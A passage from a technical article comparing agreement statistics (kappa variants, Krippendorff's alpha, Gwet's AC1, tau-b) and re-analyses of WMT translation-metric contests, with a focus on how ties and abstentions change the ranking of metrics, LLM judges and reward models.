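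### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the data set, regardless of item or rater. Because alpha is computed from pairs of ratings, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, but an item with only one rating is excluded because it has no pairs.

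The distance depends on the type of scale. The nominal distance is 0 for equal ratings and 1 for different ones. The interval distance is the squared difference between the ratings, as in quadratic kappa. The ordinal distance is the squared difference between the ratings' ranks, where all the ratings are ranked together and equal ratings share their average rank. The distance between two neighbouring scores therefore increases with how often raters use them.

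For the original judge, the pool holds 12 ratings: three 1s, five 2s and four 3s. They form 66 pairs. Fifteen of these join a 1 to a 2 and 20 join a 2 to a 3, all at a squared distance of 1. Another 12 join a 1 to a 3, at a squared distance of 4. So

D_e = (15 × 1 + 20 × 1 + 12 × 4) / 66 = 83/66 = 1.26

D_o is again 1/6, so interval alpha is 1 − 0.167/1.26, or 0.87. With the nominal distance, alpha is 0.77. The ordinal distance uses the average positions of the scores 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 6 and 10.5. The judge's mistake on v therefore has a squared distance of 16, D_e is 22.9, and alpha is 0.88.

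| Evaluator's scores for u to z | Tau-b | Kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | Interval alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| One point too generous: 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | −0.29 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Correct order, no ties: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
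| Constant: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The generous judge and the evaluator with no ties would both always pick one of the best answers, yet they score below the original judge on every coefficient of agreement. Kappa gives the evaluator with no ties the same value as the constant evaluator, which cannot choose between any two answers. The ordinal distance takes the order of the scale into account, but alpha still compares the ratings given to each answer, so it counts a shift of the whole scale as disagreement.

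Quadratic kappa and interval alpha are usually close. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for grading annotations, lists the differences between alpha and its own version of quadratic kappa for three or more raters: alpha gives more weight to items with more ratings and adds a small-sample correction, which quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows. For yes-or-no verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch show that the exact gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, is (1 − kappa)/(NR) for N items and R raters. With 100 items, three raters and a kappa of 0.6, the gap is about 0.001. On the human ratings in *Judge's Verdict*, quadratic Fleiss' kappa and ordinal alpha were both 0.79.

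A more important difference is that alpha pools all the ratings and treats the raters as interchangeable. That suits a panel of people, but in validation one side is the reference and the other is being tested. If a team computes one alpha for three people and a judge, half of the six pairs of raters don't include the judge, and good agreement among the people can hide a bad judge. Comparing the judge with each person separately avoids this.

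### Verdicts on pairs

Kappa can also measure agreement on pairwise verdicts, with the ordered categories "A wins", "tie" and "B wins". Ordinary kappa penalizes calling a win a tie as much as picking the wrong winner. Linear weights reduce the penalty for calling a win a tie to half of that, and quadratic weights reduce it to a quarter. In pair counts, the observed disagreement is [D + p(T_h + T_m)]/N, where N is the number of pairs and p is 1 for ordinary kappa, ½ for linear weights and ¼ for quadratic weights. For ordinary and linear kappa, this is Fagin and colleagues' distance K^(p) divided by N, and kappa adds only the comparison with chance.

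Quadratic kappa has a simple form here if each pair counts twice, once in each order:

quadratic kappa = 2(C − D) / [(C + D + T_m) + (C + D + T_h)]

Tau-b divides C − D by the geometric mean of the two bracketed numbers, and quadratic kappa divides it by their arithmetic mean. The two coefficients are therefore almost the same unless one side ties far more often than the other.

The original judge and the evaluator with the correct order and no ties are each right on 12 of the 15 pairs, so the weights can decide which of them ranks higher.

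| Evaluator | Ordinary kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Correct order, no ties | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Ordinary kappa is higher for the judge, and both weighted versions are higher for the evaluator with no ties. For best-of-n, the weighted versions rank the two better, because only the judge misses real differences. The margins are small and come only from the chance term, since each evaluator makes three errors that involve a tie and their observed weighted disagreement is therefore equal under every set of weights.

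Kappa on pairs also depends on which answer comes first. Suppose a team lists each of the 15 pairs only once, in alphabetical order, so that the better answer is always B. Most labels on both sides are then "B wins", so chance agreement rises and the judge's ordinary kappa drops from 0.69 to 0.44. The evaluator with no ties labels every pair "B wins", so its kappa drops from 0.67 to zero. Preference data often come in two columns, chosen and rejected. Computing kappa from such a file without shuffling the columns gives zero for every judge that makes a mistake, and 0/0 for a perfect one. Tau-b computed from the scores does not depend on the order of the columns.

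Verdicts on pairs that share an answer are not independent. The judge's one mistake, for instance, changed three of the 15 verdicts. The 45 pairs formed by ten answers to a prompt carry far less information than 45 separate comparisons. The coefficient still summarizes the data correctly, but a confidence interval that treats every pair as independent will be too narrow. Rao and Callison-Burch discuss a similar problem in rubrics, where misreading an answer once can lead to wrong verdicts on several criteria. They recommend a cluster bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic many times on random resamples of whole items. For pairs, the natural unit to resample is the prompt with all of its answers.

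### Binary verdicts

Many judges give only two verdicts, such as pass and fail. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on binary data, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, provided each rater uses both verdicts. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no information.

Their example has 100 answers. The judge and the person both pass 40 and both fail 30. The person alone passes 10, and the judge alone passes 20. To get tau-b, pair each answer that both pass with each answer that both fail, which gives C = 40 × 30 = 1,200. Pairing the two kinds of disagreement gives D = 10 × 20 = 200. The person passes 50 answers and fails 50, and so orders 2,500 pairs. The judge passes 60 and fails 40, and so orders 2,400. Then

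tau-b = (1,200 − 200) / √(2,500 × 2,400) = 0.408

The last expression is also the formula for phi, which is Pearson's correlation for two variables that take the values 0 and 1. Spearman's correlation also equals phi, because ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order, and this does not change Pearson's correlation.

Cohen's kappa for the same table is 0.400. It has the same numerator as phi but a different denominator. Let A be the number of answers the person passes times the number the judge fails, here 50 × 40 = 2,000. Let B be the number the judge passes times the number the person fails, here 60 × 50 = 3,000. Then

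phi = (C − D) / √(AB), and kappa = (C − D) / [(A + B)/2]

The arithmetic mean of A and B is never smaller than their geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. When kappa and phi are nonzero, they are equal only if A = B, which happens when the judge and the person pass the same number of answers. The gap between kappa and phi measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from the person's.

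Drift lowers kappa for a given phi but raises it for a given accuracy. Suppose a judge and a person each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 60. Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.20. If the person instead passes 30 and the judge passes 70, and they still agree on 60, chance agreement falls to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31. Alpha is about 0.20 in both cases because it pools the two pass rates. Defenders of kappa reply that accuracy rarely stays fixed in practice, since a judge whose pass rate drifts usually also agrees with people less often.

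None of these coefficients shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. If the judge in the 100-answer example had wrongly failed 20 answers and wrongly passed 10, the coefficients and accuracy would all be the same. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who uses a judge to filter out unsafe answers, and the developer needs the four counts to see it.

The equivalence no longer holds when there is a third category. If "tie" or "cannot assess" is scored as ½, between 0 and 1, converting the verdicts to ranks keeps them evenly spaced only if the top and bottom categories are equally common, so Spearman's and Pearson's correlations generally differ. Phi has no standard version for three categories. Unweighted Fleiss' kappa and alpha with a quadratic distance can rank the same judges differently, because only alpha counts a disagreement between the middle verdict and either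 end as smaller than one between the two ends.

### Verdicts of "cannot assess"

A judge that may decline to give a verdict adds another choice. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a table in which a person and a judge check whether 100 answers meet a criterion, and each marks 20 of them "cannot assess". Only 10 answers get that mark from both, so there are 70 answers on which both give a verdict.

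| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Answers counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the answer | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Dropping the answers on which either side abstained measures agreement only where both sides decided. The result applies to all the answers only if abstaining is unrelated to how hard an answer is to judge, and judges are more likely to abstain on hard ones. Counting an abstention as "not met" measures agreement on whether an answer has been shown to meet the criterion, but it no longer distinguishes a failure from a lack of evidence. Keeping abstention as a third category also tests whether the judge and the person find the same answers impossible to assess.

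Dropping abstentions lets a judge raise its score by declining the difficult cases, the same flaw gamma has with ties. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains 40% of the time is not comparable to a 0.7 from one that abstains 5% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting the share of answers covered alongside the accuracy on those answers. Best-of-n has no real equivalent of dropping an answer, since the user has to receive something. The validation should therefore treat an answer the judge declined to assess the same way the selection rule does.

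A tie lies between "A wins" and "B wins", so it makes sense to count it as half a disagreement with either. "Cannot assess" is not necessarily a middle verdict. It can mean that the judge lacks the evidence to decide, but linear weights would score it as if the judge had found the answer half right.

### Rare verdicts and Gwet's coefficient

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described cases where two raters agree almost all the time and still have a low kappa. This happens if one category is much more common than the other. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 answers, of which only 10 meet a criterion. The judge misses five of the 10 and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%, but its kappa is 0.64. With the same accuracy and an even split between the categories, kappa would be 0.90.

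Whether this is a fault depends on how kappa is used. A judge that rejected all 100 answers would be 90% accurate, so most of the first judge's accuracy requires no skill. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of zero, which is appropriate for selection because it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The main difficulty is comparing kappas across data sets, because a judge can have a high kappa on a test where half of the answers are correct and a low one where nearly all are, even if it spots errors equally well on both.

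The statistician Kilem Gwet argues for a different correction. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet objects that kappa computes chance agreement as if both raters had guessed on every item. Real raters classify the easy items for good reasons and guess, if at all, only on the hard ones, so chance can explain only a small part of their agreement. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. For two categories, with π as the average of the two raters' pass rates, it is

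AC1 = (p_o − p_γ) / (1 − p_γ), where p_γ = 2π(1 − π)

The formula assumes that raters guess by flipping a fair coin, so they agree on half of the items where at least one of them guesses. Gwet estimates the share of such items as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when passes and failures are equally common and falls towards zero as one of them becomes rare. p_γ is half of that share. For the six answers, where the scores are spread fairly evenly, AC1 is 0.75, the same as kappa. AC2 is a version of AC1 that adds weights for ordered scales.

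AC1's weak point is its estimate of guessing. Gwet treats an even split between passes and failures as a sign that raters are guessing, but a test set may be half correct because its creators built it that way. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, add that AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same pass rate π would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one category becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, and for a fixed rate of observed agreement kappa falls while AC1 rises.

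Their example has two raters who each pass 90% of the items and agree on 80% of them. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never fail the same item. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. If the raters passed 90% of the items at random, they would agree on 82%, and AC1 would be 0.78. On the 100 answers of which 10 meet the criterion, AC1 is 0.94 for the judge that finds half of those 10 and 0.89 for the judge that rejects everything. A developer screening judges with AC1 could easily accept one that can't tell which answers meet the criterion.

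Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate use, and they think other writers have exaggerated the problems with kappa. But they insist that the usual labels for kappa, under which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, don't carry over to AC1, because its values tend to be much higher than kappa's. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) had applied those labels to AC1 in a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, and many later papers did the same.

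The more common verdict can also differ between prompts, in which case pooling them can make a useless judge look good. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easy question and one right on the hard question. A judge passes every answer to the easy question and fails every answer to the hard one. It is right on 18 of the 20 answers, and because right and wrong answers are equally common overall, its pooled kappa is 0.80. Within each question, the judge gives all ten answers the same verdict, so its kappa is zero and best-of-n selection would be random. AC1 is 0.80 for the pooled answers and 0.89 within each question, so it would not reveal the problem at either level.

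## Re-analyses of machine translation metrics: giving credit for correct ties

Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for translation metrics. Several systems translate the same source texts, people rate the translations, and the organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the ratings. They measure agreement at two levels. System-level agreement uses each system's average score, so it shows whether a metric can rank systems. Segment-level agreement uses the scores of single translations, usually of one sentence or paragraph. When calculated only between translations of the same source, it is the within-prompt agreement that best-of-n selection depends on.

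### The changing WMT formula

The organizers have changed the segment-level formula several times, and each change altered what a metric gained or lost by giving two translations the same score. The last column applies each formula to the original judge of the six answers, which has C = 10, D = 0, T_h = 1, T_m = 2 and T_hm = 2.

| Years | Formula | A tie only in the metric | A tie only in the human ratings | Original judge |
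|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | Counts as a reversal | Left out | 0.67 |
| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | Left out | Left out | 1.00 |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + T_m) | Counts as zero | Left out | 0.83 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | Enlarges the denominator | Enlarges the denominator | 0.87 |

Under the 2010 formula, tying two translations could lower a metric's score but never raise it. Ordering them at random would have scored better on average, because a random order is right half the time. The 2013 formula is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, so a metric could raise its score by tying the pairs it was likely to get wrong. The 2014 formula is Somers' D given the reference, so it ranks metrics exactly as half-credit accuracy does when both are computed on the same pairs.

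All three formulas leave out pairs that people tied. Deutsch and colleagues explain that some organizers did not want to penalize a metric for a small gap between two translations with equal human scores. Others used only pairs whose human scores were far apart, to be sure which translation was better. This made sense while the ratings came from crowdworkers and ties were unreliable. Since 2020, professional translators have marked errors instead, and a translation's score is a weighted count of them, typically one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Two translations with equal scores are now more likely to be equally good.

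### Ties in the 2022 data

Deutsch and colleagues re-analysed the 2022 WMT ratings, which cover three language pairs, each with 13 to 15 systems and about 1,300 to 1,900 segments. Among pairs of translations of the same source, the experts' ratings were tied for 53% in English–German, 44% in English–Russian and 42% in Chinese–English. In English–German, both translations were error-free in 40% of all pairs.

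Metric-X and COMET-22, which are trained to predict human scores as decimals, almost never tied. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, tied between 40% and 81% of the time. GEMBA, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a score, tied between 47% and 70% of the time. The choice of formula mattered most for MaTESe and GEMBA, as the English–German results show. Ranks among the 18 metrics are in brackets, and the last two columns show three-way pairwise accuracy, a statistic that Deutsch and colleagues proposed, before and after an adjustment called tie calibration.

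| Metric | Pairs it ties | Tau-b | 2010 formula | 2014 formula | Three-way accuracy | After tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.384 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.370 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.171 (13) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.237 (10) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
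| GEMBA-GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 0.189 (11) | 0.509 (5) | 0.545 (15) |
| Constant score | 100% | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.000 (17) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first by tau-b, sixth by calibrated accuracy and fifteenth by the 2010 formula, mostly because that formula penalizes ties. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its score from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random choices add no information.

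The 2014 column is the closest to best-of-n selection, because it covers only pairs with a better and a worse translation and treats a metric's tie as a coin flip. By that measure, Metric-X has a half-credit accuracy of about 69% and GEMBA-GPT-4 about 62%. A developer who chose GEMBA-GPT-4 for its tau-b would have a metric that is reliable when it scores two translations differently but often ties them. These figures describe pairs, however, and Deutsch and colleagues did not measure the results of using the metrics to select translations.

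### Undefined values

Part of the advantage that MaTESe and GEMBA have under tau-b comes from missing data. The average leaves out segments where tau-b is undefined, such as those where a metric ties every translation. Suppose a metric has a tau-b of 0.9 on an easy segment and 0.1 on a hard one, for an average of 0.5. If it instead tied all the translations of the hard segment, its average would rise to 0.9.

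Deutsch and colleagues call this the "NaN problem", after the code for "not a number" that software returns for 0/0. They found a clear case in the English–German data, where MaTESe averaged 0.281 over 773 segments and Metric-X averaged 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X averaged 0.296. If those 773 are all among Metric-X's 1,133, Metric-X averaged only about 0.21 on the other 360, so MaTESe's average left out harder segments.

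They also showed that a developer could exploit the problem. They sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bands and gave all the scores in a band the same value. Translations of similar quality fell into the same band, which left tau-b undefined for many difficult segments. The average tau-b over the remaining segments rose sharply, even though the banded scores contained less information than the originals.

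Counting an undefined segment as zero would close the loophole, but it would also penalize a metric for tying all the translations when people tied them too. The 2014 formula avoids this problem because it is undefined only where people tied every translation, so it excludes the same segments for every metric.

### Three-way pairwise accuracy

Deutsch and colleagues' proposal was to count a correct tie as a correct answer. For each pair, the metric can prefer the first translation, prefer the second or tie them, and three-way pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which it makes the same choice as the people:

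acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

The "eq" stands for equality. The value is always defined, and doubling it and subtracting 1 rescales it to run from −1 to 1, like tau.

The earlier example with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 shows the intended effect. These scores order nine pairs and tie six. A metric with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 has C = 8, D = 1 and T_hm = 6, and one with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has C = 9 and T_h = 6.

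| Metric's scores | Tau-b | 2010, 2013 and 2014 formulas | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

The three older WMT formulas give the metric without ties a perfect score, the same as an exact copy of the human ratings would get. Three-way accuracy scores the other metric much higher, because six missed ties lower accuracy more than one reversal at the top.

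The single number can hide these differences, so Deutsch and colleagues also define precision and recall, separately for ties and for ordered pairs:

| | Formula | Original judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on ties | T_hm / (T_hm + T_m) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall on ties | T_hm / (T_hm + T_h) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Precision on ordered pairs | C / (C + D + T_h) | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Recall on ordered pairs | C / (C + D + T_m) | 10/12 = 0.83 |

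Precision on ties is the share of the metric's ties that are also ties in the human ratings, and recall is the share of human ties that the metric also scores as ties. F1 combines the two. For COMET-22 on English–German, F1 was much higher for ties than for ordered pairs at almost every tie threshold. A developer who wants to select translations cares mainly about the ordered pairs.

### Tie calibration

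Metric-X ranks eleventh by uncalibrated accuracy, below a constant score in fourth, because its decimal scores almost never tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two scores as tied when they differ by at most a threshold, ε, chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy.

Suppose a reward model gives the six answers u to z scores of 0.10, 0.35, 0.50, 0.56, 0.90 and 0.93. Their reference scores are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. With no threshold, the reward model is right on the 12 ordered pairs and wrong on the three ties. The algorithm sorts all 15 pairs by the size of the gap, then raises the threshold past one pair at a time and recounts:

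| Threshold | Pair that becomes tied | Same pair in the reference | acc_eq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 12/15 |
| 0.03 | y and z | tied | 13/15 |
| 0.06 | w and x | tied | 14/15 |
| 0.15 | v and w | ordered | 13/15 |
| 0.21 | v and x | ordered | 12/15 |
| 0.25 | u and v | tied | 13/15 |

Every later pair is ordered in the reference, so accuracy falls steadily to 3/15 when every pair is tied. The best threshold is 0.06, which gives a calibrated accuracy of 14/15, or 0.93.

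On real data, each metric has one threshold for a whole language pair. Sorting takes the most time, and the running time for n translations grows as n² log n. The pooled English–German data contain 169 million pairs of translations, too many to search conveniently, but a sample works almost as well. Deutsch and colleagues sampled as little as 10% of the pairs and saw errors of at most 0.0025 in the threshold and 0.00004 in the accuracy.

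For Metric-X, the new ties fell mostly among high-scoring translations, which suggests that the threshold mainly identified pairs of error-free translations. Calibration raised Metric-X from 0.325 to 0.605, which moved it above MaTESe, a metric that already produced many ties and stayed at 0.582.

Calibrated accuracy is easy to misread because it has a high floor. A constant score is right on every human tie and wrong on everything else, so it gets 0.534 in English–German, while the best metric gets 0.605. All 18 metrics fall within that seven-point range. The metric REUSE has a tau-b of −0.074, so it tends to order translations the wrong way round, yet its calibrated accuracy is also 0.534. A wide enough threshold counts almost every pair as a tie, which hides REUSE's mistakes. They would show up in best-of-n selection, which uses the raw scores without a threshold.

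### Fitting the threshold to the test data

Choosing the threshold on the same ratings used to rank the metrics gives each metric a setting it would not have in use. Deutsch and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer by fitting them for BLEURT-20, another metric with decimal scores, on the 2021 data and applying them to 2022, and the reverse. In English–German, the threshold moved by 0.03 and accuracy changed by about 2% in relative terms. The threshold transferred badly in Chinese–English, where people tied only 23% of pairs in 2021, compared with 41% in 2022. With so few ties in 2021, the best threshold for that year was close to zero.

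They defend the method by arguing that every metric gets the same treatment and that the threshold is meant for comparing metrics, not for reuse. They also cite a precedent in speech translation, where evaluators choose the sentence boundaries that suit each system best before scoring it. They concede that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer.

The threshold also allows a translation to tie with two others that do not tie with each other, so a developer cannot turn these ties into a consistent ranking. Deutsch and colleagues note that pairwise significance tests have the same limitation.

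Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) challenged the claim of equal treatment in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They took a version of GEMBA that outputs error-based scores and added random noise too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. The noise broke ties at random and added no information about quality, so a fair statistic should not have ranked the noisy copy above the original. They did the same with MaTESe, then varied the share of human ties in the 2023 Chinese–English data by randomly removing tied or ordered pairs.

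When human ties were rare, the noisy copies scored well above the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA would have ranked second and the original GEMBA second to last. At higher tie rates, the copies' scores converged with those of the originals.

The noisy copy of GEMBA has an advantage because calibration can either restore the original ties, with a tiny threshold, or leave them broken at random, with a threshold of zero, whichever scores better. Calibrating the original can only add ties. Let q be the share of GEMBA's tied pairs that people also tie. Keeping the ties earns credit on a share q of these pairs. Breaking them at random earns nothing on the human ties and is right on half of the rest, for a total of (1 − q)/2, so it scores higher whenever q is below one third. Half-credit accuracy would not create this advantage, since the noisy copy and the original have the same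 expected score under it.

Fitting the threshold on separate data does not remove the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for calibration and varied its tie rate. The ranking was unstable, and metrics with decimal scores fell in it when the calibration tie rate differed greatly from the 24% in the test data. They still prefer separate data, because the threshold then cannot match the test set's ties exactly. As a longer-term solution, they suggest working out what a given score difference means for each metric and setting the tie ranges in advance.

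### Sentinel metrics and pooled agreement

Perrella and colleagues call the two noisy copies sentinel metrics, meaning deliberately flawed metrics that should rank low. If one ranks high, the statistic or the data is probably at fault. They also trained three sentinels on past human ratings with essential information missing. The first received only the source text, the second only a human reference translation, and the third only the translation being scored. The first two cannot measure translation quality because they give every translation of a source the same score. The third can assess fluency but not whether the translation preserves the meaning of the source.

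In the pooled Chinese–English data, the source-only sentinel had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, and GEMBA had 0.45. The sentinel had probably learned that some sentences are hard to translate and get low ratings for any translator. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same source, the sentinel's correlation fell to zero and GEMBA moved into the top group. A developer using the pooled results to choose a metric for best-of-n could have picked the sentinel, even though its scores don't depend on the translation.

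Some of the strongest trained metrics may rely on the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble, which led the 2023 contest, correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel and at 0.65 with human ratings. It almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although people rated many of these perfect or nearly perfect. Perrella and colleagues note that the sentinel and XCOMET have similar designs and training data, which probably accounts for part of the correlation.

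### The size of the differences

Within-source comparison still produced questionable rankings. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) found that the sentinel metric given only the translation ranked sixth of 26 by calibrated accuracy on the 2024 English–German data, ahead of COMET-22 and BLEURT-20. They also treated two further rounds of human ratings as metrics on the 2023 data, and these ranked only fifth and eighth in English–German. This may be partly because the human ratings have few levels, so calibration can do little to raise their accuracy, as with GEMBA.

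DiIanni and Deutsch blame three-way accuracy for ignoring the size of differences. A pair that differs by one punctuation error counts as much as a pair in which one translation reverses the meaning. Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), subtracts the scores within each pair and correlates the differences across all segments:

PDP = Σ ΔxΔy / √(Σ Δx² × Σ Δy²)

Here Δx is the metric's difference on a pair of translations of the same source, and Δy is the human difference. Tau-b has the same form, with +1, −1 or 0 in place of each difference. PDP needs no threshold because a tie is a difference of zero, and a small gap on a tied pair lowers PDP very little. For a single segment, PDP equals the Pearson correlation. In the example with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, PDP is 0.71 for the metric that finds all the ties and 0.83 for the one that orders the top two correctly,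 which reverses their ranking under three-way accuracy.

Under PDP, the sentinel fell to sixteenth and the two human rounds rose to first and second. DiIanni and Deutsch also built an artificial metric for each type of translation error, which detected every error of that type and no others. The PDP scores of these metrics had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average penalty that people gave each type of error, compared with 0.30 for three-way accuracy. Three-way accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors of each type (0.66, compared with 0.40 for PDP). Three-way accuracy therefore favours metrics that catch many small errors, while PDP favours metrics that catch serious ones.

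For best-of-n, the size of a difference matters because regret depends on how much worse the chosen answer is. A single extreme score can distort PDP, but DiIanni and Deutsch consider this less serious than sensitivity to ordinary noise, since developers can often find and cap extreme scores. PDP also assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing in every segment, which may not be true for reward models trained only on pairs that share a prompt.

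### Soft pairwise accuracy for comparing systems

Exact ties are rare at the system level because each score is an average over hundreds of translations, but two systems can still be too close to separate. From 2021 to 2023, WMT used ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and human raters ranked in the same order. Without ties, this equals (1 + tau)/2. A metric that misordered two systems lost all credit for that pair, even if human raters could barely tell the systems apart.

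Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics via Soft Pairwise Accuracy*, replaced each win or loss with a degree of confidence. For two systems, they randomly swap which system produced which translation of each segment and recompute the difference in average scores, 1,000 times in all. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and about 0.5 if the two are level. They compute one p-value from the human scores, p^h, and one from the metric's scores, p^m. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of systems of

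1 − |p^h − p^m|

| Human p-value | Metric's p-value | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Soft pairwise accuracy gives full credit when the metric and the human ratings both show a statistical tie, and about half credit when only one of them does. If every p-value were 0, 0.5 or 1, it would equal 1 − K^(½)/n, where K^(½) is Fagin and colleagues' distance and n is the number of pairs.

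The finer scale separates metrics better. In the English–German contest of 2022, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics 11 different values, including a five-way tie. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric a different value and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163. Over six data sets, the average increase was 31%. Soft pairwise accuracy was also more stable when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the systems. However, a stable statistic can still measure the wrong thing, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics.

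The statistic also penalizes a metric for being more certain than the human ratings. If the p-value is 0.20 for the human ratings and 0.01 for the metric, both give the same winner, but the metric gets a credit of only 0.81. Some of the uncertainty in the human ratings may come from noisy raters or a small sample, in which case a more consistent metric would lose credit for its consistency.

### Current practice and LLM judges

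In 2023, WMT adopted calibrated three-way accuracy for segments, applying it only to translations of the same source, and also used the pooled Pearson correlation that Perrella and colleagues criticize. In 2024, it made calibrated accuracy its only primary statistic for segments and adopted soft pairwise accuracy for systems. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) kept both statistics in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. WMT (2026) describes its 2026 evaluation task as a continuation of the 2025 task.

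Tau-b is still used elsewhere. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 contest, pairs it with soft pairwise accuracy and describes tau-b as measuring a metric's ability to select the best translation of a source. That description is too generous, because in the example from Deutsch and colleagues, the metric with the slightly higher tau-b picks the second-best output.

The 2025 results show how much the tie rule can matter for LLM judges. The organizers gave 12 general-purpose language models a standard prompt and compared them with other metrics on 14 language pairs.

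| Evaluator | System level (soft pairwise accuracy) | Segment level (calibrated acc_eq) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.797 | 0.368 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems, but at ranking single translations it was far behind chrF, which only counts letter sequences shared with a human translation. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such simple metrics surprising. They say the harder and longer source texts and the wider range of languages may explain it, but that the result needs more analysis.

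Ties probably explain much of the judges' low scores. The source-only sentinel ties every pair of translations of the same source, so its score of 0.193 is also the average share of pairs that people tied. That is far below the 53% in the English–German data of 2022. Most raters in 2025 used a slider from 0 to 100, and the organizers had chosen source texts that the systems translated in different ways. Random decimal scores would get about half of the remaining 81% of pairs right, for a score of about 0.40. Eleven of the 12 language models scored below that.

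The low accuracies most likely arose because the judges gave many translations the same score and got no credit for those pairs, although missing scores may also have contributed. A judge that ordered translations worse than chance could hardly rank systems as well as Claude 4 did. Under half-credit accuracy, each of these ties would have counted as half a point, and a judge with any real skill would have scored above 0.5.

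## How reported results for judges and reward models change with the treatment of ties

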